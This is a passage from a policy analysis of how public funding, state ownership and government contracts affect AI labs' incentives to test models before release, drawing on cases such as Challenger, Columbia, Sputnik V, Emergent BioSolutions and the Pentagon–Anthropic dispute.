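The economist János Kornai noticed that state factories in socialist Hungary seldom closed, however much money they lost. The state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he called this a "soft budget constraint". Managers expected a rescue, so they worried less about costs and spent more effort bargaining with officials.

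A government may keep rescuing a company it regrets funding. Suppose a state has spent €10 billion on a lab that needs another €2 billion to finish a model worth €3 billion. The project loses €9 billion overall, but the state can't recover the €10 billion, so paying the last €2 billion leaves it €1 billion better off than stopping. A lab that foresees this won't take a threat of closure seriously. The orderly shutdown that Tan and colleagues want for a failed Public AI Company would face this problem.

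Economists usually treat a soft budget constraint as a source of waste, but it could also give a lab time to test. The result depends on which losses the state covers:

| What the lab expects the state to cover | Value of testing to the lab | Cost of delay to the lab | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €150 million | €1.5 billion | Release |
| 95 per cent of losses from delay | €150 million | €75 million | Test |
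| 95 per cent of losses from delay and from accidents | €7.5 million | €75 million | Release |

The state's best promise would therefore be to cover the cost of approved delays and leave the lab to pay for accidents. That promise would be hard to keep if hospitals and ministries relied on the lab's models, because the government could hardly let the lab fail after an accident, and the lab's managers would know that. The state could still dismiss the managers, which might worry them more than the lab's losses would.

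### How public and private operators compare

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether American public bodies break safety rules more often than private operators that do the same work under the same laws. Their data covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals subject to clean-air rules from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for facility type, several measures of local income and population, and differences between states.

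| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | About 9% more likely |
| A high-priority breach, usually of pollution limits | About 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health standards | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results properly | 29% more |
| A fine after a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely |

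The differences in other punishments were only 1 to 3 per cent and not statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro think money explains much of the gap in compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges.

Of the violations in the data, failures to test and report are the most like an AI lab skipping its evaluations. A utility may breach a health standard because its river is dirty, whoever owns it, but its managers control whether it tests on time. Public utilities compare worst with private ones on testing and reporting.

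Some of the difference may arise because public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private ones don't want as customers, which local income figures capture only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters in the federal data, public ownership no longer made a statistically significant difference to clean-air breaches. Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he said that privatisation can reduce accountability, and that public bodies might comply better with stronger incentives and more help.

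American nuclear power offers a test of whether stronger profit incentives make a dangerous business less safe. Starting in 1999, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs, so an idle reactor cost them little. The new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that, if anything, safety had improved at the sold ones.

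Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell, though such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. The reactors also produced more electricity. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that safety and output improved for the same reason. A safety incident can shut a reactor for months, so an owner who wants to keep selling electricity has a reason to maintain it well.

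Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make the reactors measurably more dangerous.

Most of the sellers were already private companies, so this is also not a clean comparison of public and private owners. One exception was the New York Power Authority, a state body that agreed to sell two reactors in 2000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Power Plant Purchases, Mergers and Management Rationalisation*. Hausman points out that her result also depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. It might not hold for an owner who expects to close the plant soon anyway. She could not measure the risk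 of a catastrophe directly.

In most countries no regulator can quickly shut down an unsafe AI model, so a lab's profits don't depend on safety in the way a nuclear reactor's do. A lab could keep selling a model for months after a worrying incident. If a regulator could suspend the model, private owners would have more reason to test it before release.

### Sputnik V

The Russian state developed, invested in, sold and regulated the Sputnik V vaccine. The Gamaleya centre, a research institute under the health ministry, developed it. The Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, helped to pay for it and marketed it abroad. On 11 August 2020 the health ministry registered the vaccine, and President Putin announced that it was the first in the world.

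Gamaleya had tested its vaccine on 76 volunteers, of whom only 40 had received both doses. A trial of 76 people has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a side effect only if the effect occurs in at least about one person in 25. The day before, an association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the ministry to wait for the main trial, which had not yet begun.

The early registration saved little time in protecting Russians. When mass vaccination started in early December, officials said about 100,000 people in high-risk groups had received the vaccine. By then, the fund had already announced a first efficacy result from the main trial. The August registration mostly brought Russia publicity and a head start in export talks. On the day of registration, the fund said more than 20 countries had requested a total of a billion doses.

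The vaccine then turned out to work well. In February 2021 Denis Logunov and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that it was 91.6 per cent effective against symptomatic Covid-19, with 16 cases among 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 among 4,902 given a placebo. They linked no serious side effects to the vaccine. A later study in Hungary, which did not rely on Russian data, also found strong protection, especially against death.

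Foreign regulators doubted the data and the manufacturing. In April 2021 Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports. It said the documents it had received did not establish the vaccine's safety and indicated that some batches contained virus able to reproduce, which the vaccine's design should have prevented. Gamaleya denied this, and Brazil later allowed limited imports under strict conditions. Independent scientists led by Enrico Bucci pointed to inconsistencies in the published results and asked for the underlying data. World Health Organization inspectors found problems at one of the factories. The European Medicines Agency began a review in March 2021, but neither it nor the WHO ever approved the vaccine, although about 70 countries did.

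The good results do not justify the August decision, because nobody could have known them then. CureVac's vaccine also looked promising in early trials but failed in a large one. Early registration may also have reduced trust in Sputnik V. In a February 2021 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 62 per cent of respondents did not want to take it, though many Russians were wary of any vaccine.

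The effect of state ownership is harder to judge, because Russia was in the middle of an epidemic and the government also wanted the prestige of being first. But private ownership alone would not explain why Pfizer and Moderna waited for their trial results, since both had a great deal to gain by being early. They needed approval from an agency that did not own their vaccines, whereas the Russian ministry that could have made Gamaleya wait was also in charge of it.

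### The proposed American stakes

In 2026, American politicians began to discuss public ownership of shares in the leading AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) compares the two main ideas: voluntary stakes, which President Trump favours, and compulsory ones, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June. It would require AI companies to pay a one-time tax of half their shares to a public fund, and would also tax shares they issue later, including those they give to staff. The Congressional Research Service reports that a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and that the government would receive votes and board seats along with the shares. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, the bill would apply to any AI or advanced robotics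 firm with more than $200 million in gross receipts, so it would probably cover many firms besides the industry leaders. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends to the public and support housing and other needs.

OpenAI's own offer is much smaller. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the company has reportedly proposed donating 1 to 5 per cent of its shares to a public wealth fund, after more than a year of talks with the White House. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* says officials have also discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. If the shares belonged to millions of individual children, the government might have no vote.

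None of these plans would finance a lab. A company that donates shares or hands them over as a tax receives no money for them, so it needs revenue and private investment as much as before. Under the Sanders bill it might need them more, because investors would own only half of what they had paid for. Britain's new AI fund does put public money into start-ups, but its £500 million is far too little to pay for a frontier lab.

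The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions this conflict. Axios gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion, which would be worth $60 billion. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $150 billion, and a safety rule that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the government $1.5 billion. If the government owned half the company, the rule would cost it $15 billion. Voters who received dividends from the fund would also have a reason to oppose the rule.

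American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* adds that a government with shares in today's leading companies would be tempted to protect them from new competitors. A government could also use its board seats for purposes other than safety. The Pentagon, for example, is already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Supporters of public stakes think the critics overlook the benefits. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that such stakes can bring "civic dividends" as well as money.

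A government stake's effect on safety depends largely on how many votes it carries. A donated 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in the company's sales but very little power to delay a model. The Sanders bill would give it a much larger conflict of interest, but also enough votes to stop a release.

State ownership might also slow the race between companies. In Gan's model, labs hurry because each wants to beat the others and counts only its own share of the danger. A fund that controlled all three labs would not care which of them won. If it tried to maximise their combined value, it would choose the pace of Gan's common rule, at which the probability of catastrophe is 6 per cent instead of 75. It would do so even if it did not care about the public, because a catastrophe would wipe out its own shares.

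In practice, a fund with half the shares would have to deal with private investors who might prefer one company to win, and it would not include Chinese labs. A common owner might also let the companies raise prices, which would support American Action Forum's complaint about competition. A fund that considered only its returns would still have too little reason to wait when the risk was an accident that would harm the public without ruining the industry.

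Little has come of the proposals since July. The Congressional Research Service still described the Sanders bill as a proposal in its overview of 28 August, and warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. It also reported that, as of July, the White House had published no details of its own plan. Without those details, it is unclear whether the government would have any say over releases or would only earn more when the companies sold more.

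## Living on government contracts

A government can have a great deal of power over a lab as a customer, even without owning any of it. Procurement revenue comes from products the lab already sells, unlike an advance purchase commitment, and the contracts usually run for a few years before renewal. A public lab could easily earn most of its income by running models for ministries, hospitals and the armed forces.

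### One buyer or many

A ministry that provides most of a lab's income can press it to launch sooner or rewrite its rules. A single subscriber among millions can't, because the lab would lose little if that person left. The ministry might want a new model before an election, a feature that the lab's testers distrust, or fewer restrictions on what the model may do. It can also ask for things that ordinary customers can't get, such as access for its own inspectors or another six months of testing.

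In the base case, six more months of testing are worth €150 million to the lab. Suppose the lab has a €1 billion government contract, and delivering the next model six months late would cut the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points. Waiting would cost the lab an expected 0.3 × €1 billion, or €300 million, so it releases the model without the extra testing. It would do the same for any cut of more than 15 points. If the lab instead has five contracts of €200 million each, and the delay cuts the chance of renewal by 30 points for only one of them, the expected loss is €60 million, so the lab does the extra testing.

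| Who buys, and how they react to six months' delay | Expected loss from waiting | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer; the chance of renewal falls by 30 points | €300 million | Releases |
| Five equal buyers, of whom one reacts in this way | €60 million | Tests |
| Five equal buyers, of whom three react in this way | €180 million | Releases |
| One buyer that renews only if the lab completes the tests | Nothing, because an early release would lose the contract | Tests |

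Five buyers therefore protect the lab only if they decide independently. Governments may not, since a war or a pandemic can make them all impatient at once.

A lab with many private customers also faces pressure, because it has to keep up with its rivals' launches and its customers can switch in a day. A ministry with a five-year contract can't leave so easily, and if the ministry is patient, the lab might have more time than it would have in the private market.

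### The Space Shuttle's customers

NASA, the American space agency, paid for most of the Space Shuttle programme from appropriations, but had won support for it by promising frequent and economical flights. It also sold space on board to companies with satellites to launch. In 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle the main launcher for the government's military and civil missions, and Congress and the White House wanted a reliable schedule and prices that could compete with those of foreign rockets.

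On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the accident, devoted a chapter of its report to schedule pressure. One early plan had called for a flight every week. By 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, but flying just nine in 1985 strained its staff and equipment, and the commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 planned for 1986.

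The commission traced part of this pressure to commitments to customers, which required NASA to launch a certain number of flights a year on schedule. It thought such considerations "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

The schedule affected safety in several ways. NASA had put off buying spare parts to save money, so technicians took parts from one shuttle to get another ready, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Each swap risked damaging something. Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue and shift work contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen during another shuttle's launch attempt on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before the planned lift-off. The two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year.

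NASA was also launching faster than it could learn from its flights. It held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, engineers finished inspecting the previous mission's booster rockets and found that one of the rubber joint seals had eroded. A seal of the same kind failed on Challenger. An AI lab that releases a model every few months might likewise have to approve the next model before it understands what went wrong with the last one.

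Some customers asked NASA to postpone their launches because of technical or financial difficulties. NASA usually agreed, never charged the penalties it was entitled to, and then had to rearrange other missions. One request to move a communications satellite changed the cargo of four flights. NASA caused some of its own trouble by trying to please everybody. Harold Draughon, one of its managers, said that it would have had to start refusing such requests to meet its 1986 schedule.

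It is harder to show that the schedule caused the accident. Everyone with a key role in the launch decision testified under oath that nobody outside had pressed them, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had. The booster joint had been badly designed from the start, and both NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come to accept the risk of flying with it. NASA was also working to a tight schedule before it lost Columbia in 2003, even though the shuttle no longer launched commercial satellites by then.

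Another supplier and customer, Thiokol and NASA, had a more direct part in the launch decision. The day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below 53°F (12°C), because the cold could stop the seals from working properly. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it although its engineers still objected. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

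Thiokol's position was close to that of a lab with one large government contract. Its experts had found a reason to wait, its customer was unhappy with the answer, and its managers gave way within hours. The case also shows why a lab's testers should be able to report directly to whoever makes the final decision, since NASA's senior officials heard only what the managers had agreed between themselves.

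### A vaccine factory on reserve

Emergent BioSolutions, an American company, had long relied on selling anthrax and smallpox vaccines to the US government. In May 2020 the government gave it a $628 million contract to reserve factory capacity for Covid-19 vaccines, mainly at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Emergent had to keep the plant ready to manufacture to federal quality standards. Johnson & Johnson then agreed to pay it $482 million, and AstraZeneca $174 million, to make their vaccines there.

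The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Congressional staff wrote it for two Democratic chairs and criticized the Trump administration, which had awarded the contract, but they relied heavily on the companies' own emails and documents.

Officials had plenty of warning:

| Date | Warning |
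|---|---|
| April 2020 | The federal agency that funds medical defences against biological threats finds a "failure of quality systems" at the plant; FDA inspectors find untrained staff and poor separation between work areas |
| June 2020 | The FDA tells Emergent that it doesn't consider the plant ready for commercial production; audits by both vaccine companies find further faults |
| July 2020 | Another government audit reports three critical problems |
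| September 2020 | An internal Emergent document says "Our risk is high!" |
| November 2020 | An outside consultant tells Emergent that its work breaks federal manufacturing standards |

Emergent's head of manufacturing admitted in June 2020 that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and said he had been warning senior executives for years. In July the government nevertheless added $30 million to the contract to reserve more capacity. Emergent began producing AstraZeneca's vaccine later that month, before it had fixed all the faults.

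In October and November, microbes spoiled seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the company sent its own specialists to Baltimore. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags warning of a possible quality problem from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant who was there believed they had removed them to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

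In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The government stopped production and withheld further payments from Emergent, the manufacturer. It had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November. By May 2022, nearly 400 million doses had been lost, including 60 million that expired while the FDA was deciding whether they were safe. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reported another 135 million.

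Emergent's dependence on federal contracts gave it a reason to hide bad news, and the removal of the tags looks like an example. An AI lab that depended on one contract would have a similar reason to hide a worrying test result from its customer. But dependence doesn't explain everything, since most of Emergent's temporary workers had little or no experience of making medicines, and everyone was in a hurry because of the pandemic. The company denies that it obstructed anyone, and KFF Health News quotes a spokesman as saying it had been "forthcoming with the FDA".

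The government also depended on Emergent, because it wanted capacity immediately and the company had a plant and a long record as a supplier. A senior FDA official later said "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough. Ministries that relied on one lab for their AI services might be just as willing to overlook a bad report.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its buying power to make a lab drop its safety rules. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*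 (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

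On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

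Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

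The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under the law at issue in her court. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

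In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one, which for now lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

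Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon with a reasonable argument about who should control the armed forces, saying that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. On the other side, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

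In this dispute, a large buyer pressed a lab to drop restrictions, not to release a model faster. But part of Anthropic's objection was that Claude wasn't ready for one of the uses the Pentagon wanted to allow, which is much like a tester's objection to releasing a model too soon. An independent evaluator could help settle whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, but not whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens, which is a political question.

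The agreement was worth at most $200 million, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The wider ban was more dangerous because it reached other customers. If it stood in full, Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the value of the agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA. In the base case, this would be like one of the five buyers persuading the other four to leave too.

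Anthropic still refused, but it had a large commercial business and could go to court. A public lab that sold mostly to its country's defence ministry would have less other income to fall back on. If the government also owned the lab, ministers could replace managers who refused.

### Public buying as steady income

Government orders can also protect a lab by giving it a reliable income. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle-sized powers commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in certain fields to AI suppliers from the group. The commitments would be binding for a set period and reciprocal, so Japanese and Korean companies could compete for European contracts and European companies for theirs. Critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics would come first.

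Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Most of this is unrelated to AI, but 0.5% of it would be €10 billion a year, roughly what the *CERN for AI* plan needs in each of its first three years. Much of the money is already in public budgets, so governments would not have to agree on new taxes or joint borrowing. Brookings compares the idea to the launch orders that helped Airbus. A company with signed contracts can raise money against them and invest before it has a large market.

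The proposal faces legal obstacles. World Trade Organization rules and the EU's own procurement law limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the group would have to rely on security exceptions. The EU has proposed a law that would make public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases.

Brookings bases its case on scale and independence from the United States and China, and it concentrates on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure. Steady orders might also make developers more careful, though Brookings doesn't claim this. A lab with contracts from several countries would depend less on any one of them, and a buyer with a five-year contract couldn't punish a six-month delay by declining to renew until the term was nearly over. The first buyers would also include operators of power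 grids and railways, who have good reasons to prefer a reliable model to a new one.

Other parts of the plan could bring the pressure back. Brookings wants milestones tied to deployment, which would set deadlines for putting AI into use. It also presents the contracts as something to borrow against, which could add lenders' deadlines to those of the buyers.

A lab with foreign customers faces a further risk, because its home government can cut them off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

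### Terms that leave time for testing

A lab that lives on government contracts can reduce the pressure by staggering their renewal dates. If the five buyers in the base case each signed for five years and one contract came up for renewal each year, at most two buyers would be deciding whether to renew during a six-month delay. Even if the delay annoyed all five, the lab would expect to lose €60 million, or €120 million if two renewals fell within it, and would still test. The other buyers could see whether the delay had been worthwhile before making their own decisions.

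The contracts could also require independent acceptance tests, as an advance purchase commitment can. The Pentagon had part of such a system for Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. They gave each version realistic tasks and compared its behaviour with that of people and other models. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

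But the Pentagon was testing a product for its own use, so it may have paid less attention to dangers that would mostly affect other people. Outside testing did work at one point in the Emergent case, when Johnson & Johnson caught the contaminated batch before it reached the public.

Governments can also pay for availability instead of delivery. Under an availability payment, the buyer pays a regular fee as long as a service is ready to use, regardless of how much the buyer uses it. Governments often pay for privately built roads and hospitals this way. Suppose a ministry pays a lab €400 million a year. If the fee starts only when a new model arrives, a six-month delay for extra testing costs the lab €200 million, so it releases the model without that testing. If the lab can earn the same fee by keeping an older, approved model running, it loses no fees by waiting.

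Such a contract needs an exception for safety problems. If the lab found a dangerous fault and took its only approved model offline for three months, it would lose €100 million in fees, which gives it a reason to leave the model running. The ministry could let the lab return to an earlier version without losing income, or keep paying part of the fee while an outside evaluator confirmed that the withdrawal was necessary.

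Emergent's federal contract paid for availability and did not require it to finish a given number of doses by a given date, but Emergent failed anyway. It still had reason to keep the production lines moving because Johnson & Johnson was paying it by the batch, at $2.5 million each in the first year, and AstraZeneca paid more than $21 million for 18 batches that had to be abandoned or rejected.

The government also paid Emergent to have a plant ready without enforcing the contract's requirement that it meet federal standards. The FDA said in June 2020 that the plant wasn't ready, but payments continued until the contamination came to light the following spring. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who works carefully for a fixed fee, Emergent neglected the work. An AI contract could prevent this by stopping the fee automatically when an independent evaluator finds that the lab has neglected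 its tests, so that payment would not depend on officials who badly want the model.

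## Rushing without lenders or customers

Officials who are eager for a result can also rush a public body that has no lenders or customers. If this happens often, a public lab funded without loans or sales contracts could still release its models too early.

Political pressure adds to financial pressure. Suppose the managers of the lab in the base case count ministers' anger over a six-month delay as a €100 million loss. The extra testing is worth €150 million to the lab, so it tests. If the lab also has a €2.4 billion loan, six months' interest raises the cost of waiting to €160 million, and it releases the model without the extra testing. But if the managers counted the ministers' anger as a €200 million loss, political pressure alone would be enough to make them release the model, and the loan would make no difference.

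Two American programmes, both funded by Congress, show how strong the pressure to rush can be even when a programme has no debt to repay or sales to make.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a federal laboratory identified swine flu in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen had fallen ill and one of them had died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. Scientists believed that a similar virus had killed about half a million Americans in 1918 and 1919. On 24 March President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress approved the money within three weeks. A later law barred the manufacturers from making a profit on the swine flu vaccine they sold to the government.

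The campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people between 1 October and 16 December, but the pandemic never came. According to CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns*, the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be roughly 400 cases. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* reports that vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely to develop the syndrome as unvaccinated ones, mostly within six weeks of the injection.

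Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision from documents and interviews for the next health secretary. They found that the government's vaccine advisers privately put the chance of the virus spreading at between 2 and 20 per cent but did not tell one another their figures. Some may have thought it equally unlikely that the virus would be as deadly as in 1918. If the chance of each was 2 per cent, the chance of a repeat of 1918 would be 1 in 2,500. Five days after the advisers met, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

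David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote the memo that went to President Ford. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters they needed, so they had to know within about two weeks whether to make it. The government could have ordered the vaccine then and decided later whether to use it, but Sencer asked for both decisions at once. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him.

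Sencer's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. Vaccinated people need about two weeks to become immune, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. But this was a reason to decide in advance what evidence would start or stop the vaccinations, which the government never did. Neustadt and Fineberg list "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the main features of the affair.

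Neustadt and Fineberg are convinced that party politics did not drive Ford's decision, although he was fighting for his party's nomination and had lost the North Carolina primary the day before his announcement. His advisers had told him that he could not win politically, because people would blame him whether or not a pandemic came. Fear of blame for doing nothing had more influence. One participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford rejected it. Some of the experts also saw a chance to show the public what preventive medicine could do.

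The 1976 swine flu campaign is poor evidence that political pressure reduces testing. The CDC waited for the largest flu vaccine trials up to that time, and held back children's doses for a second round. A trial would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government's mistake was committing to use the vaccine before it knew whether anyone needed it. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if ministers announced a launch date at the start of training, before anyone knew what the model could do.

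A president's personal backing can also make a programme harder to stop. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, draw this lesson from helping to run the campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg agree in the last chapter of their book that Ford should not have been the programme's public face. But after a Minnesota health official reported the first case of paralysis to CDC in late November, Sencer recommended a halt on 16 December and Ford agreed the same day. There was still no pandemic by then, which made it much easier to give up the vaccine.

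Sencer and Millar still defend the campaign, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Sencer lost his job over the affair and had a reputation to protect, but he and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate.

### NASA's date for the space station

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget. NASA hoped to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by launching Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the agency as "on probation" and at risk of losing support for expanding the station further. The shuttle no longer had commercial customers, so the pressure to meet the launch date came from the White House and Congress, which decided NASA's budget.

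The target date of 19 February was realistic when NASA chose it. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole shuttle fleet, and NASA then had to fit ten flights into less than 16 months, but it kept the date. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. The shuttle and station managers scheduled work over holidays, planned a third daily shift and skipped or postponed some tests. By December they expected to be one or two months late anyway, but the official target didn't change.

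In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged part of a booster rocket. Each time NASA had previously noticed foam coming off that part of the tank, it had opened a formal anomaly, which engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time the managers only asked for a study. They set its deadline after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following launch, Columbia's. On 16 January 2003 foam from the same place hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

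While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about the foam mainly because of the schedule. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, wrote to a colleague that the earlier argument for flying despite the foam loss "was lousy then and still is". She had asked about that argument because she was preparing the next flight.

The evidence on how much the date affected these decisions is mixed. According to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, said that every manager denied feeling schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The investigators believed the workers, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an "artificial requirement" in its report. But the Board's formal finding is only that the date "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including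 the one about Atlantis.

NASA had also tolerated the foam for years before the date was set. In 1992 it classed foam damage as an "accepted flight risk" and launched one shuttle before resolving the foam loss on an earlier flight. After the Atlantis flight, managers had another reason to hurry, because the next shuttle had to collect a station crew before they exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also thought NASA had handled the 2002 grounding well, even though the grounding used up most of the spare time in the schedule. The date probably strengthened an existing bad habit.

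NASA may have kept rushing even after the deadline was gone. After the accident, its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised a flexible schedule. But in 2005, seven members of the outside group he had set up to monitor the reforms wrote that NASA still put schedule ahead of safety, PBS News Hour (2005) reported. The group's two leaders, however, thought the shuttle was safer than it had been in 2003.

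### Yearly budgets

A lab that relies on appropriations has to keep asking for more money. Suppose the lab in the base case receives €3 billion a year. If it expects to lose more than 5 per cent of that, or €150 million, for having no new model to show at the next vote, it releases the model without the extra testing.

With yearly votes, a six-month delay has a one-in-two chance of including a vote. With seven-year pledges like CERN's, the chance is only one in 14, but €21 billion depends on the vote. On average, a delay puts the same amount of money at risk under either arrangement. But with long pledges, the lab knows years ahead when the vote will come and can plan its releases well away from it.

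Yearly budgets create another deadline when agencies lose whatever they don't spend. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week. The computer projects they bought that week had substantially lower quality ratings. A public lab might also rush to buy chips or outside evaluations to use up its grant. The Justice Department, which may keep some unspent money for later computer projects, had only a small year-end rise in that kind of spending. A lab could ask for the same right, so that it could postpone a test into the next financial year without losing the funding.

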